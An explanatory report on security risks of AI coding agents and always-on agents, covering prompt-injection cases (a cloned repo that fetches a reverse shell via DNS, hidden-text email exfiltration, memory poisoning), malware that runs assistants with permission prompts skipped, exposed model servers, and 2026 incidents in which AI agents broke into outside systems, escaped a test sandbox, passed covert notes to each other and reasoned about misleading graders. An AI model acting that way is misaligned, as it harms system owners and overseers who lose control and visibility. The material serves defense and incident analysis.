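A permission prompt can also display a command accurately and still tell the developer very little. In June 2026, Mozilla's bug bounty programme 0DIN demonstrated this with a public GitHub project that contained no obviously malicious code. In 0DIN's *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, a developer downloads the project and asks Claude Code to get it running. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* sets out what happens next:

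1. Claude Code reads the project's setup instructions, which look normal, and follows them.
2. A Python package fails on first use, as the attacker intended, with an error message that says to run an initialisation command.
3. Claude Code runs the command to fix the error.
4. The command starts a script that fetches a piece of text from a DNS record and runs it. The text opens a connection to the attacker's server, which gives the attacker a command line on the developer's machine.

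The harmful text is never in the project, so neither a code reviewer nor the agent can find it there. The attacker can replace it at any time and could leave the record harmless until a particular target installs the project. The text is also encoded, so its usual signature doesn't appear on the disk or the network, according to SecurityWeek.

A developer who approved each command would have seen only a request to initialise a package that had just reported it needed initialising. Refusing it would have taken unusual suspicion. The connection produces no on-screen notice, so the developer would not have noticed it afterwards either. The best chance of catching the attack was to read the script before running it. 0DIN describes every file as boring enough to pass review, which seems generous, since a script that runs whatever a DNS record contains is dangerous even if the record is currently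 harmless. But few people read every script in a project they only want to try out.

Someone installing the project by hand might well have run the same command. The agent mainly removes the chance that a person might stop to question it, and does so for every project it sets up. 0DIN recommends that agents show what a command will execute, including the scripts it calls. That would have exposed the fetch in this case, but it can't guarantee that the user sees the final code, because a server can return one text when the harness checks and another when the script runs.

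Some flaws let an attack run without an approval prompt, so paying careful attention to prompts doesn't protect the developer against them. Another post by Rehberger, Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, describes how hostile text could make the tool leak API keys through DNS requests without the user's approval. Anthropic fixed this in early June 2025. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists related flaws in other tools. In versions of the Cursor editor before 2.3, commands built into the shell could run even if the developer's allowlist was empty. In GitHub Copilot, hostile text in a source file could make the agent change the editor's settings to approve terminal commands automatically.

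### Malware that calls the assistant

In the Nx attack of August 2025, the malware itself started the assistant on the developer's machine. Nx is a set of build tools that includes Nx Console, and developers install it about six million times a week. According to *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's account of the attack for Nx, the attacker stole the project's npm token through a workflow that inserted pull request titles into a shell script. This was the older flaw, which can be exploited without a model. The attacker used the token to publish 19 malicious versions of eight packages within about two hours, and some stayed available for around four hours.

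Installing one of these versions automatically ran a script that collected environment variables and GitHub and npm tokens. The script then checked whether the machine had the command-line assistants Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q. It ran each assistant it found in non-interactive mode, with the option that skips permission prompts, and asked it to list files that might contain secrets. The script then used the victim's saved GitHub login to create a public repository and upload what it had found.

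The assistant received the request as if it were the user's own prompt, so this wasn't prompt injection, and training a model to distrust outside text would not have helped. The model could only object to the request itself. Leaving the search to an assistant let the attacker put less recognisable search code in the malware, but it also made the malware depend on a program whose behaviour varied.

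The attacker changed the request during the attack. McCarty (2025), in *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, found four versions and ran each with Claude and Gemini on a Mac.

| First published (UTC) | How the request presented the search | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22:31 | Looking for cryptocurrency wallets and keys | Refused every time | Complied every time, listing 37,810 files in one run |
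| 23:54 | An authorised security test | Listed 181,071 files | Listed none at first, then about 408,000 |
| 00:17 | A general search for configuration files | Worked in 2 of 10 runs | Failed every time |
| 00:37 | The same search, leaving out source code | Listed 89 files | Found none |

The large totals include files with common names and extensions, such as licences and ordinary notes, so most of the files would contain no secrets. Claude failed because it recognised the first request as harmful, whereas Gemini usually failed because it kept to the current folder or couldn't write its list outside it. McCarty suspects that the attacker hadn't tested the later versions and was experimenting on the victims.

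*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the cloud security company Wiz, examines leaked data from more than a thousand victims. About half had at least one of the three assistants installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the time. Gemini refused less often, but its restriction to its working folder stopped almost a quarter of its runs. In many other cases, the assistant searched only Nx's own folder, and the malware uploaded 14 or 15 harmless files from it. Wiz also found that mentioning a security test in the prompt led to refusals, although Claude had complied with that version of the prompt in McCarty's test.

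The assistants helped the attacker steal data in fewer than a quarter of cases. The malware uploaded over 20,000 files that the assistants had picked out, but those files contained fewer than 100 unique working secrets.

The conventional parts of the malware did much more damage. Wiz counted more than 1,700 users whose secrets were made public, and more than 2,000 verified secrets in total. Attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to publish more than 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts, and later over 500 more from a single organisation. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub removed the repositories that exposed them.

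The assistants' poor results are only mildly reassuring. Some runs failed because the victim had no credit left or had never approved the mode that skips permissions, and a more patient attacker could have tested the wording of the requests in advance. Newer models may refuse more of these requests, but they are better at searching a machine when they comply.

A developer who watched the installation had nothing to approve, because the malware had already answered the permission prompts. Later signs included an unfamiliar public repository and a line in the shell's startup file that tried to shut the computer down. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations affected by the attack, and most said they hadn't known they were affected. Nx recognised the packages as fake because they lacked provenance, a signed record of which pipeline built a package. npm lets people install packages without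 this record, so its absence didn't automatically stop anyone from installing the fake ones.

StepSecurity reports that the malicious Nx Console extension of May 2026 targeted Claude Code's settings file, along with the credentials that Nx listed. The extension tried to steal the assistant's configuration and, as far as these accounts show, did not ask the assistant to search for credentials. In the Cline incident three months earlier, the attacker installed a new agent on people's machines. Neither attack repeated the 2025 technique, possibly because ordinary code finds credentials more reliably.

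### AIShellJack and automatic approval

Code editors with built-in agents seem like a useful comparison, because they have a graphical interface and usually a developer in front of it. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested two of them, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, with a system called AIShellJack. It opens a real project in the editor, adds an instruction file containing a hostile request, asks the agent to reorganise the code, and records which commands the agent runs. The 314 hostile requests covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do once they reach a system.

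Cursor, with automatic model selection, ran the attacker's commands in 66.9% to 84.1% of tests, depending on the project. Across the editors and models compared on one project, the rate ranged from 41.1% for Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 83.4% for Cursor with automatic selection.

To get these numbers, Liu and colleagues turned on automatic approval in both editors, removed the limits on terminal commands, and used a script in place of the developer. The tests were therefore unattended runs in a graphical program. The results can't show how much a person's approval would have helped, but they are still relevant to many people at their desks, since developers often turn on automatic approval themselves.

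The success rates also depend on what counts as a successful attack. AIShellJack counted an attack as successful if the commands the agent ran at least partly matched the expected ones. When two of the researchers checked 339 results by hand, they agreed with the system's verdict 99.1% of the time and found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had fully carried out the harmful action. Each test ran only once. The wording also affected the results. In a smaller set of 20 requests, 15 worked when the file presented the action as a compulsory first step, but none did when it gave only a debugging purpose.

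The two studies measured different things, so AIShellJack's much higher rates aren't directly comparable with those from the Nx attack. Nx's malware needed a working assistant, a search in the right folder and a file with a usable secret, while AIShellJack only needed the agent to run the command. Both sets of results come from 2025 models, and later models have resisted at least some kinds of injection much better.

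A developer who was watching could have caught many of these attacks, because the commands didn't fit the task. Reorganising code doesn't require new user accounts or a search for cloud credentials. In one test, Cursor's agent searched the entire disk for such credentials and then narrowed the search to the home folders, so an attentive developer would have had some time to stop it. In another, the agent described a change to the computer's login rules as sensitive and asked the developer to review the commands first. With automatic approval on, a developer might not read such a request before the command ran.

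Liu and colleagues also tried an indirect version, in which the hostile file contained instructions for the agent to put the commands in the project's source code and run the program. In 277 of 314 tests, the agent wrote code that included the harmful pattern. They argue that this gets around terminal approval, because a developer who has refused every suspicious command will still run the program later as part of normal work. Reading the changed code first would reveal the commands, but the study involved no developers, so it did not measure how many would do that.

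## Agents that run continuously on servers

An always-on agent runs for weeks on a server or a spare computer and starts a new task whenever a message arrives or a timer fires, whereas a console tool usually stops when the developer closes the terminal. Compared with a single run, an always-on agent adds a network address that other computers may be able to reach, mail and file logins that stay valid for months, memory that carries over between tasks, and charges that accumulate even when nobody is watching.

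OpenClaw, the agent that the tampered Cline package installed, is the best-known example. Its owner talks to it through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that the number of copies visible on the internet grew from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week in late January 2026, when the agent first became popular.

OpenClaw also works between messages. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a timer normally wakes the agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist in a file. OpenClaw calls this a heartbeat. If nothing needs the owner's attention, the agent replies with a fixed code and OpenClaw discards the reply.

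### Model servers that strangers can use

Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own hardware, has no built-in authentication, so its security depends heavily on which networks it accepts connections from. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ollama in the Wild* that an ordinary installation accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. The official container image accepts them from every network the computer is attached to, and many tutorials tell users to choose the same setting so that they can reach the model from another device. Unless a firewall blocks the connection, anyone on the internet can then run, add or delete models. Deleting or replacing a model could disrupt any agent that relies on it.

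Xu and colleagues scanned the whole IPv4 address space every day from February 2025 to February 2026. They counted only addresses that returned a valid Ollama response to a request sent without a password. The daily count rose from 10,473 to 16,059. Over the year they found 152,137 different addresses. About a quarter appeared on only one day, while a tenth appeared on at least 90 days.

The often-repeated figure of 175,000 exposed Ollama servers is a cumulative count. *Silent Brothers*, a joint project by SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys, recorded 175,108 hosts over 293 days. Just over a third of them appeared only once, and a core of 23,000 produced most of the activity.

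Some reports of rapid growth have a similar problem. insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* says that a search on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, found over 25,000 Ollama servers in April 2026, up from 1,139 for the same search in September 2025. It says Shodan had become better at recognising Ollama, but that this can't explain a 22-fold increase. However, Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) counted about 10,600 public hosts that September, so Shodan must have been missing most of them. The real increase was probably closer to two- or threefold.

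Many of these servers would be of little use to an intruder. Censys sent two harmless questions to each of the 10,600 hosts in its study, and only about 1,500 responded to at least one. The most common model in Xu and colleagues' data, found on about 6,400 servers a day by January 2026, is 271 MB, too small for most agent work.

SentinelLABS reports that 48% of hosts advertise tool calling and rates this as the most severe risk. But Ollama advertises the feature when a model can write tool calls, and a harness has to carry them out, so the figure doesn't show that a stranger could run tools on those hosts.

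Outdated software is a more direct danger. In February 2026, LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* found 12,269 reachable Ollama servers, of which roughly 1,000 ran versions with a known flaw that lets an intruder take control of the container and often the whole machine. Owners seldom fix such flaws. Xu and colleagues tracked five flaws and found that at most 2.9% of the addresses running a vulnerable version had upgraded by the end of the study. The scan would have missed any owners who upgraded after their address changed, but the result is consistent with people setting up servers and forgetting about them.

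### How many OpenClaw gateways are open

An OpenClaw gateway, the program that connects the agent to its messaging apps and control page, is a better target for attackers than a server that only runs a model, because it comes with tools and logins. Counts of reachable gateways from early 2026 differ by a factor of 100, mainly because the search criteria differed.

Censys searched for the title of the control page. The security company SecurityScorecard searched by title and then by the page's icon, according to Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*. Mynavi News' *数千のOpenClawインスタンスがアクセス可能、設定の確認を* (2026) reports a Shodan search. Later figures come from the CyberDesserts blog post *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) and from Claw Times, which relays an interview in which a Cato Networks executive ran a Censys search.

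| Date (2026) | Method | Gateways found | Reported by |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 31 January | Page title | 21,639 | Censys |
| February | Shodan search | 4,765 | Mynavi News |
| February | Page title | 24,034 | Techzine |
| February | Page icon | 40,214 | Techzine |
| February (peak) | SecurityScorecard's software fingerprint | 135,000 | CyberDesserts |
| Late March | Live Censys search in an interview | About 500,000 | Claw Times |
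| 31 March | Censys' software fingerprint | 63,070 | CyberDesserts |

Both figures from late March come from Censys data, but one is eight times the other. The lower figure is easier to trust because CyberDesserts published its query and checked that the scans were recent. The higher figure still appears in research literature, including *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents. CyberDesserts concludes that exposure fell by 53% after February, but it compares counts from two companies, so some of that fall may come from the change of method.

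These totals don't show how many gateways lacked authentication. Censys noted that most of the gateways it found still required an access token. *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable*, a university security alert from HKU ITS that dates from when OpenClaw was called Clawdbot, put the number without authentication at more than 900.

In a separate measure, SecurityScorecard classed 12,812 instances as open to remote code execution, in which an outsider runs programs on the machine. Exploiting one of the flaws it cites required the owner to click a malicious link, which then stole the token. The attack worked even on gateways that listened only locally, which internet scans cannot find.

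Some owners unknowingly removed the protection. Mynavi News explains that early versions of OpenClaw automatically trusted connections from the computer they ran on. Many owners put a reverse proxy, a program that accepts outside connections and passes them on, in front of the gateway. Since the proxy ran on the same computer, every stranger's connection seemed to come from that computer, and OpenClaw let it in without a password.

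OpenClaw has since tightened its defaults. According to its documentation, the gateway requires authentication even for local connections, and setup creates a token. It will not start on a wider network without authentication configured. By default, the gateway listens only locally on ordinary machines but on every network in a container. This may explain why SecurityScorecard described the wider setting as the default while Censys and OpenClaw describe the local one.

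### Logins that outlast the task

Unlike a temporary runner, an always-on agent has to keep its credentials so that it can check mail or answer messages at any hour. According to Techzine, an intruder could steal data from an OpenClaw machine, including API keys, service passwords, SSH keys and browser profiles. The intruder could also send messages as the owner.

According to Mynavi News, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly used an agent's unprotected control page to obtain an Anthropic API key, a Telegram bot token, Slack credentials and the agent's past conversations. An intruder with those credentials could keep using them after the owner closed the page to outsiders.

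A running agent can also continue a task after its owner has withdrawn permission. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) summarises a Trail of Bits audit that confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of them high-severity. One lesson was that a long-running process has to recheck its permissions as it works. OpenClaw fixed the flaws by its August releases. But ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, notes that version 2.0 stores credentials unencrypted and leaves its new sandbox for untrusted code off by default.

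### ShadowLeak

A strong password on the gateway doesn't stop strangers from writing to the agent. If the agent reads its owner's mail, anyone who knows the email address can send it text.

Radware demonstrated such an attack in 2025 on Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that carries out long research tasks by itself. Nakibly and Babo, who later collected the injection attempts on GitHub, led the work. In Radware's *ShadowLeak*, an attacker sends the user one email with instructions hidden in tiny or white-on-white text. When Deep Research goes through the user's Gmail inbox, it reads the instructions along with the genuine mail, then uses its web access to send private data from the inbox to the attacker.

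Deep Research runs on OpenAI's servers. The mail travels from Google's servers to OpenAI's, and the stolen data goes from there to the attacker's. None of it passes through the employer's network or the user's computer, so the company's firewall and the computer's security software have nothing to inspect. Earlier attacks on chat assistants made the user's device load an image from an address containing the stolen data, which at least produced a request on the user's side.

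The user sees nothing unusual either. Radware calls ShadowLeak a zero-click attack because the victim never has to open the email. The attack still needed a Deep Research run that read the inbox, so users who had never connected Gmail were not exposed to this version.

Radware reported the ShadowLeak flaw on 18 June 2025 and OpenAI patched it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* also reports that OpenAI has fixed it. Even after the patch, hosted agents run on the provider's servers, so a company whose staff connect mail to any such agent can't watch the agent's outgoing traffic on its own network and has to rely on whatever limits and records the provider offers.

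### How one message can act in later runs

An attack like ShadowLeak ends with the run, unless the agent writes something down. OpenClaw keeps long-term notes in ordinary files, including one called MEMORY.md, and loads them at the start of each session. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, studied how a stranger's message could end up there:

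1. Someone posts a false claim where the agent will look, such as a forum it monitors.
2. A heartbeat wakes the agent, which reads the post. OpenClaw runs heartbeats in the same session as the owner's conversation, so the post joins that conversation's history, although the chat window doesn't display it.
3. The owner later asks the agent to save what it has learned. The agent saves the claim too, often without noting where it came from.
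4. In a new session, the agent loads its notes and repeats the claim as something it knows.

The claim doesn't have to contain an instruction. In one test, a post recommended a software package version with a known security flaw. A filter that looks for hostile commands would find none in such a post.

Zhang and colleagues ran the tests on a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for agents. They used five OpenClaw agents, all based on Claude Haiku 4.5 but with different personalities, and nine false claims about software, finance and academic papers. After each agent had read a claim and done some unrelated tasks, the researchers asked it to save its notes in one of several ways. They then started a new session and gave the agent a task in which the claim could mislead it.

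| Request to save | Claim saved | Agent misled later | Misled later with web search available |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% | 11.1% |
| Direct instruction | 64.4% | 42.2% | 22.2% |
| Request to review the session and update MEMORY.md | 91.1% | 75.6% | 42.2% |

The wording of the request greatly affected how many claims the agents saved, and with no request they saved none. That last result is only partly reassuring, because some configurations also have the agent save notes automatically before OpenClaw shortens a long conversation. Each row of the table covers only 45 combinations of five agents and nine claims, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

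The attacker in this study can post publicly and create several accounts, but can't see or change the agent's files, prompt or software. The tests otherwise favoured the attacker, because the researchers directed the agent to the false post, made its author a moderator and filled the replies with agreement. The agreement mattered more than the author's rank, and an attacker with several accounts can fake it. In a further experiment, the agent had to come across the false post among many others while browsing, and some claims still reached later sessions. All the tests used a version of OpenClaw from 24 January 2026. A fix proposed in February would remove uneventful heartbeats from the session history, but the researchers point out that heartbeats would still share a session with the owner.

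The agent's configured personality also affected how often the claims misled it. In single-session tests without web search, they misled the agent configured as bold 61.1% of the time and the sceptical one 16.7% of the time. An owner who chooses an agreeable assistant may therefore make it easier to deceive.

Other studies suggest that a poisoned memory mostly affects tasks on the same subject. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), attacks designed to change a model's answers worked from start to finish in 41.0% to 73.9% of cases when the later request was closely related to the planted memory, and in at most 1% when it wasn't. In the same study, planting memories in commercial assistants succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts with both ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

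High success rates for memory attacks need careful reading, because an attack can plant a memory without changing the agent's later behaviour. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) measures later influence only among the memories that the agent saved. An attack that plants 90% of its memories and changes behaviour in half of those cases works 45% of the time overall. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that a well-known earlier attack, with over 95% success at planting and over 70% at changing behaviour on most datasets, got those results in largely idealised conditions. *MemoryDojo* (2026) found large differences between the five memory systems it tested. Planted text that was not tuned to these systems changed later behaviour in up to 45.7% of cases.

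A stranger could also try to change the agent's schedule. OpenClaw agents can edit their own working files, including the checklist they read at every heartbeat. If hostile text caused an agent to add a line to that checklist, the agent would read the line 48 times a day at the default interval. Meged's attack on Codex, in which one run wrote an instruction file for the next, relied on the same weakness. Deleting the original message or restarting the agent wouldn't undo the change, because the files survive both.

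### What a long run costs

An always-on agent costs money even when nobody is using it. Model providers usually charge by the token, and the harness resends the accumulated text at every step, so the owner pays for the same text many times.

If a run starts with s tokens and each step adds d more, the first call sends s tokens, the next sends s + d, and the nth sends s + (n − 1)d. The total input over n steps is

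ns + d × n(n − 1)/2

A run that starts with 20,000 tokens and adds 2,000 at each step uses 3.45 million input tokens over 50 steps, with 1 million from the starting text and 2.45 million from the added text. At $4 per million input tokens, the run costs $13.80, not counting the model's output. Doubling the run to 100 steps raises the input to 11.9 million tokens and the cost to $47.60, about 3.4 times as much.

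Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed and cached. If repeated text cost a tenth of the normal price, the 50-step run would cost about $1.80. To get the discount, the harness must begin each call with exactly the same text and make the calls in quick succession, so an agent that wakes every half hour may save less.

Heartbeats cost money even when there is nothing to do. If each one needs a single call with 20,000 tokens, 48 a day cost $3.84 at full price, or about $115 a month. The cost rises as the owner's conversation gets longer, because the heartbeats run in the same session.

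This makes an always-on agent an easy target for denial of wallet. Anyone who can trigger the agent by email can send 1,000 messages for almost nothing, and if each starts the 50-step run above, the owner pays $13,800 before caching discounts. The attacker can also send fewer messages and make each run longer, for example by linking to large documents or describing a problem that takes many steps to investigate. A spending cap would limit the loss, but once the agent reached it, it would stop answering genuine messages too.

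One pull request in the GitInject tests cost $1.11, and it would have cost about $1,110 if an attacker had submitted it 1,000 times. That was an expensive run, and a typical one would cost less.

### Using someone else's model

Other attackers want to use the model at someone else's expense. They can use an exposed model server directly or steal an API key, whose owner is then billed. An exposed Ollama server has no per-token charge, but SentinelLABS points out that its owner still pays for the electricity and the machine while the attacker uses it to write spam or phishing messages.

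HackingPassion reports that attackers have been selling access to other people's model servers at half price. The account is second-hand, from a site that also sells hacking courses, so it is weak evidence of how large the trade is. The key that O'Reilly found on an OpenClaw control page is a better-documented example of how someone could get access to a paid model. He was looking for security flaws, but a thief could have used the same key to run up charges for its owner until the key stopped working or the account reached a limit.

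People are looking for such openings. The SANS Internet Storm Center runs decoy servers that record what strangers try to do to them. Between 10 March and 13 April 2026, one of its contributors logged 52 requests that mentioned OpenClaw, Claude, OpenAI or Hugging Face. CyberDesserts cites data from the monitoring company GreyNoise, which saw 9,993 IP addresses probing OpenClaw's usual port on 31 March and classed 3,282 of them as malicious. Other programs use that port too, so some of the probes may have been aimed at something else.

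## Why trouble in unattended runs is noticed late

When an agent starts doing harm in an unattended run, it usually continues until the run ends or someone notices. In the best-documented cases from 2026, that took days or weeks. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which has far more staff and equipment to monitor them than most owners do.

### How delay multiplies harm

The exposure window is the time from an agent's first harmful action until someone stops it. It consists of the time to notice (tₙ) and the time to stop (tₛ). An agent that takes r actions a minute will take

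r × (tₙ + tₛ)

actions in that window, and the harm grows roughly in proportion.

Suppose an agent takes 20 actions a minute and its owner checks on it once a day. Trouble can start at any time between checks, so on average it lasts half a day before the owner looks, and the agent takes 14,400 actions in that time. If the trouble starts just after a check, the agent takes 28,800 actions before the next one. In a chat, an attentive user reads each reply before asking for anything else, so the trouble lasts for one reply. A reply can involve dozens of tool calls, which is still far fewer than the number of actions the unattended agent takes.

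| How often the owner looks | Average wait | Actions before anyone looks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every hour | 30 minutes | 600 |
| Every day | 12 hours | 14,400 |
| Every week | 3.5 days | 100,800 |
| Every 30 days | 15 days | 432,000 |

If the owner needs an hour to stop the agent after noticing trouble, the agent takes another 1,200 actions in that time. This adds little to the total for an owner who checks once a day, but triples it for one who checks every hour. An owner who gets better at noticing trouble therefore also needs a quick way to stop the agent.

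The table assumes that whoever looks will recognise the problem. If each check catches it with probability p, and the checks are a time I apart, the average time to notice is

I × (1/p − 1/2)

If each daily check has an even chance of catching a problem, the problem goes unnoticed for a day and a half on average, or 43,200 actions at one every three seconds. If the chance is one in ten, the average is nine and a half days. Real delays may be longer than these averages, because someone who overlooks a problem on Monday may overlook it on Tuesday for the same reason.

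Harm isn't always proportional to the number of actions. Posting an access key in a public comment takes one action, and stopping the agent a minute later doesn't make the key secret again. The harm then depends on how long the key keeps working. A pipeline job that lasts ten minutes can take at most 200 actions at this rate, but its comment stays public after the job ends, and the same trigger may start the job again many times before anyone checks.

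Harm can also escalate quickly. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they went from running code on one part of its system to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Someone who checked once a day could have missed the entire escalation.

### Six incidents in 2026

Several AI companies acknowledged in 2026 that their agents had entered outside systems without permission. In the two best-documented cases, the Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins, the agents were trying to finish tasks that OpenAI had given them, and no outside attacker was directing them.

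| What happened | When | Who noticed first | Operator knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI, reviewing old runs | 11 August | 24 September |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| OpenAI agents used a German wiki to exchange messages | By June | The wiki's moderators | – | By 7 September |
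| Anthropic's agents entered outside systems during misconfigured tests | From April | – | By 30 July | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems | May | – | By September | September |
| OpenAI models made an accidental attack during tests by the UK AI Security Institute | July | – | By 5 August | By 5 August |

A dash marks what the known dates don't establish. The dates for Anthropic and Google are when the companies spoke publicly, and either may have known much earlier.

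In the wiki case, Fortune (2026) reports that moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June, and that one agent responded by pointing the others to a backup page. The activity later stopped abruptly after visitors connected to OpenAI came to the site. The researchers who described the case took this as a sign that OpenAI employees had found out and shut the agents down, but that is an inference. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, the company discussed the matter publicly only after Reuters reported it.

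OpenAI described the UK tests in a post about outside evaluations of its models. Willison (2026), who linked to the post on 5 August, quotes its account of another case, in which the testing company Irregular accidentally left a test connected to the internet. The test's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real one, treating it as part of the same task.

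### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian government body, it turned to the portal that publishes statistics for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

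| Event | Date (Australian Eastern Standard Time) | Time since previous event |
|---|---|---:|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | |
| OpenAI's security team has a record of the break-in | By 12 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | 29 days |
| The agency's staff see the email | 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | 35.5 hours |
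| They confirm the flaw in the portal | 15 September | 4 days |
| The government tells the public | 24 September | 9 days |

It was still 18 June in UTC when the break-in happened, which is why many reports use that date. Time zones may also explain why Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) gives 11 August as the date OpenAI detected it.

OpenAI, the operator, took 54 days to notice the trouble, and the agency didn't learn of it for another 29. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had learned to inform people even when its information was partial. OpenAI's email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day, so the agency's round-the-clock security centre didn't help. The prime minister's office and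 the national cyber security officials heard nine days after the email arrived.

The damage seems to have been small. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI had found no evidence that it accessed patient records. OpenAI also found no sign that the agent had set up lasting access, so the delay probably didn't give it more time to act. But the delay left the server exposed to any other attacker who found the flaw, which let anyone run instructions there without an account or password. The agency didn't start fixing the flaw until mid-September, about 12 weeks after the agent had found it.

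The agency's own systems never issued an alert about the break-in. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the official investigation to examine why. At the inquiry, Kwon agreed that the break-in might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The government accepted 18 recommendations from an urgent review in November, including one to consider requiring such incidents to be reported within a time limit. But it didn't publish the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), so the public still has no explanation of what the agency's systems missed.

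OpenAI found the June break-in only because it was searching old runs after the attack on Hugging Face (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). This was partly luck, because OpenAI might not have searched those runs if the agents hadn't attacked Hugging Face in July, or if Hugging Face hadn't noticed them.

OpenAI has since begun monitoring models in training in real time. Kwon said this let the company tell the New South Wales government about a later break-in within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This is one case, described by the company, but it suggests that much of the earlier delay was avoidable.

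### Warnings before Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and tried to cut the test environment off from the internet. The agents reached the internet anyway through an internal server that supplied them with software packages. They then searched Hugging Face for material that would help them pass the test.

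A technical report that OpenAI published in August shows that people at the company had seen signs of trouble several times before the attack:

- On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the package server as a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to the test and found that agents were using the server to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.
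- On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had made the server unavailable, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it with tighter limits.

The tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again shortly after midnight UTC, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, another alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network. While investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored, and on 20 July they warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials in response to its own break-in, and OpenAI learned from this that the attacker was its own software (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental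 attack*).

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. That is fair, though they are easier to recognize in hindsight. An agent in a hacking test is supposed to behave like a hacker, so a network scan may not have looked very alarming. OpenAI also says that the managers responsible for detecting incidents didn't know about the message board or grasp what it meant when they restarted the tests.

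The simple model therefore leaves out the time someone needs to understand a sign of trouble after noticing it and before stopping the agent. After the June alert, OpenAI took 23 days to connect its agents with Hugging Face, much longer than the monitoring tool took to raise the alert.

Stopping the agents took time as well. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began shutting down the test at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, took full control of a machine that hosted the package server, and created an administrator account. Four days later, OpenAI's staff reported that everything using that family of research models had been shut down. On 29 July they found and shut down one more version.

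### Steps that nobody reads

The clearest reason for late detection is that no person sees what an unattended agent does between the start of a run and its result. OpenAI had detailed traces of its agents' runs, but no one read them until after the attack. It then found that the models had been "highly explicit" in their written reasoning about attempts to mislead the software that graded them. OpenAI already monitored such reasoning, but mainly when employees used agents for coding, and much less in research runs like these.

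A person in a chat might also have removed the cause of the trouble. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task. It referred to files on Google Drive, which the agent couldn't open without internet access. A chat assistant would normally have told the user that the links didn't work, and the user could have supplied the files. The unattended agent kept looking for a way to finish and eventually tried to reach the internet through the package server. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note on the server asking whoever found the note to upload the file. Other agents found such notes and wrote their own, and the message board grew from these notes.

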